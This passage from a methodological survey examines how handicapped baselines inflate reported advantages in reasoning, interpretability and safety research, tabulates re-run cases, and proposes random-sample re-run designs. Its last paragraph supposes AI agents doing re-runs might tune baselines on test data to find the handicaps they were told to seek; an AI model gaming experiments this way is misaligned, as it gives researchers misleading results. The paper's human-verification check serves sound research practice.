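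*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the source of the standardised score, tested models before and after training. The original paper on the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15%. In the re-run, on a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three trained models scored 28.9% to 31.3%, which is well within the variation between runs. But training gave real gains when the model hadn't already learned from another model's reasoning. On MATH-500, the Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%.

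In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced another weak baseline to software bugs. They examined papers that compare methods mixing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a baseline of fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Training code often splits a batch into pieces and adds up the updates computed from each piece. In one memory-saving mode of DeepSpeed, a popular library, only the first piece had any effect. A second bug, in other software, weighted answers of different lengths incorrectly.

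Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuning baseline's average over six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from fixing the DeepSpeed bug. LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, has a published average of 52.7 on those tests, so the baseline gained about 130% of LUFFY's original lead and now scores higher. Unequal tuning also weakened the baseline for another method, SRFT. When Limozin and colleagues gave that baseline better training settings, SRFT's lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1, a 72% reduction. The reduction is 66% if the original lead is calculated from the baseline score in SRFT's paper.

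The re-run may also have handicapped a rival method, LUFFY, which averaged 46.3 on mathematics in Limozin and colleagues' own version but 50.1 in its inventors' report. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0, which beats both figures, but the published one is the fairer comparison. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9.

### The cases in interpretability and safety

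The next table brings together the interpretability and safety comparisons from earlier sections. A negative gap means the baseline won after the re-run. An empty cell means the published results don't include a usable figure.

| Comparison | Original gap | Gap after re-run | Share closed | Kind of handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVPO over Activation Oracle, questions about a text | 0.201 | | | Missing input |
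| Reading the text over Activation Oracle, backtracking | | | Over 100% | Missing input |
| AttnLRP over older LRP, image transformer | 3.66 | 0.13 | 96% | Conversion |
| GAE over naive LRP, BACE molecules | 0.029 | −0.032 | 210% | Conversion |
| ACDC over HISP, edges in IOI | 0.080 | | | Conversion |
| Grad-CAM over gradient methods | | | | Different layers |
| MEMIT over fine-tuning, 10,000 CounterFact edits | 18.2 | 8.0 | 56% | Training procedure |
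| MEMIT over fine-tuning, 10,000 ZsRE edits | 8.7 | −7.5 | 186% | Training procedure |
| ROME over fine-tuning, single CounterFact edits | 22.3 | 6.1 | 73% | Training procedure |
| UltraEdit over fine-tuning, general capability | 35.5 | 1.6 | 96% | Training procedure |
| TRADES over adversarial training, errors under attack | | −0.2 | | Stopping time |
| DPO over ORPO, chat | 8.6 | −0.7 | 108% | Training stages |
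| KL over gradient difference, unlearning | 0.244 | −0.005 | 102% | Tuning |
| DiffMean over SAE, concept detection | 0.247 | 0.025 | 90% | Feature choice |
| LoRA over SAE, steering | 0.450 | 0.458 | −2% | Feature choice |

The two MEMIT rows use fine-tuning runs without extra facts to retain, while the ROME row includes such facts and may overstate the handicap. The steering row uses the feature that AxBench itself reselected. The two later replies report scores for different concepts, so they can't supply what is missing.

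The median of the 11 shares is 96%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how much of a typical advantage in these fields is an artefact. Most of these baselines got a second run because somebody suspected a problem, and a re-run that changes nothing is harder to publish. The rows also aren't independent, since four of them concern fine-tuning as a baseline for model editing. In reinforcement learning, one library bug affected many papers, so counting each paper as separate evidence would exaggerate how often researchers make such mistakes.

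None of these comparisons used a model with more than about nine billion parameters. The optimizer results show that an advantage can shrink as models get larger even when the baseline is well tuned, but the effect of a handicapped baseline might not change with size in the same way.

People who re-run comparisons also favour particular methods. Yang and colleagues repaired fine-tuning for model editing while proposing their own version of it. Someone who wants the old method to win can keep tuning it until it does. Achtibat and colleagues are an exception, because they improved a rival to their own method and reported that it performed nearly as well.

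### How often and how much

The average effect of handicaps on a field depends on how often they occur and how large they are. If 30% of comparisons had a handicapped baseline, and a re-run closed 90% of the gap in those and none in the rest, the average share closed would be 27%. The table of cases covers only the size of handicaps in a selected group of comparisons.

The reviews of whole groups of papers are more informative about frequency, but they count different things. McGreivy and Hakim counted papers that broke a rule, yet three of the ten networks they re-ran still kept some advantage. The retrieval study counted baselines that scored below a fixed threshold. The review of LoRA variants counted papers that used a fixed learning rate, which could handicap a baseline but doesn't prove that it did. None of these counts can be applied directly to interpretability.

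### A sample that would answer the question

An unbiased estimate needs a random sample of comparisons, drawn before anyone knows which baselines look weak:

1. List every paper from chosen conferences and years in which a new interpretability or safety method beats an existing one.
2. Use a fixed rule to pick one comparison per paper. McGreivy and Hakim took the figure in the abstract if there was one, then looked in the conclusion, the introduction and the main text.
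3. Draw papers at random, with a known probability for each.
4. Fix the tuning budget and the validation data in advance, and let the inventors of both methods comment on the plan.
5. Re-run the baseline alone to measure the handicap, then give the new method the same extra tuning to measure its real advantage.
6. Publish every result, including those where nothing changed.

Let yᵢ be 1 if the re-run closes at least half of the gap in paper i, and 0 otherwise. If πᵢ is the probability of drawing that paper and N is the number of papers on the list, the estimated share of papers that lose at least half of their lead is

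P̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the papers drawn. Suppose the list has 100 papers on steering and 300 on other topics, and the team draws 25 from each group. A steering paper then stands for 4 papers and any other paper for 12. If 15 of the steering papers and 5 of the others lose at least half of their lead, the estimate is (15 × 4 + 5 × 12) / 400, or 30%. The raw count, 20 out of 50, would have given 40%.

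The estimate is unbiased for what this re-run procedure would find on the whole list, but a larger tuning budget might uncover more handicaps. Noise can push a paper across the 50% line in either direction, especially if its original gap was small, so each comparison needs several runs.

Papers that nobody can re-run are a bigger problem. In the extended study of recommender systems, simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible networks, but another 14 weren't reproducible. The share beaten among all 26 could be from 42%, if none of the 14 would have lost, to 96%, if all of them would have. A team can narrow this range by asking authors for code and trying harder to reproduce a random sample of the papers it couldn't re-run.

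Even a perfect sample of published papers leaves out the comparisons that authors ran but didn't report. For example, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are generally slower than standard solvers, and found that only 7 compared the speeds anywhere in the text. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 made the comparison in the abstract.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, propose a statistical correction for unpublished results. They assume that accuracy follows a smooth curve as the number of patients in a study grows, with noise and overfitting that are larger in small studies. They also assume that researchers publish only results above some threshold, and they fit the curve that best explains the published results given that threshold. For recognising schizophrenia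 from brain scans, they estimate an accuracy limit of 73% (with an interval of 70% to 81%), and a later study of 1,100 people reported 80%. For autism they estimate 87% (80% to 93%), but a large study reported 75%, so the correction can be wrong. Applying it to method comparisons would require a substitute for the number of patients, perhaps the number of test questions, and the same assumptions would have to hold.

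The main practical obstacle to re-running comparisons is the labor involved, which AI agents that can install code and run experiments could reduce. An agent could re-run every paper on the list, but it might misread a method or, if told to look for handicaps, tune the baseline on the test data. People would therefore need to repeat a random subset. Suppose agents find that 40% of all 400 papers lose at least half of their lead. People then carefully re-run a random 50 of the 400 and find that 30% lose that much, where the agents had found 44%. The agents' figure is 14 points too high in the subset, so the corrected estimate for the whole list is 40 − 14, or 26%. This correction works even if the agents are often wrong, as long as the subset is random and the human re-runs are sound. But the less accurate the agents are, the more papers people have to repeat to get a precise estimate.
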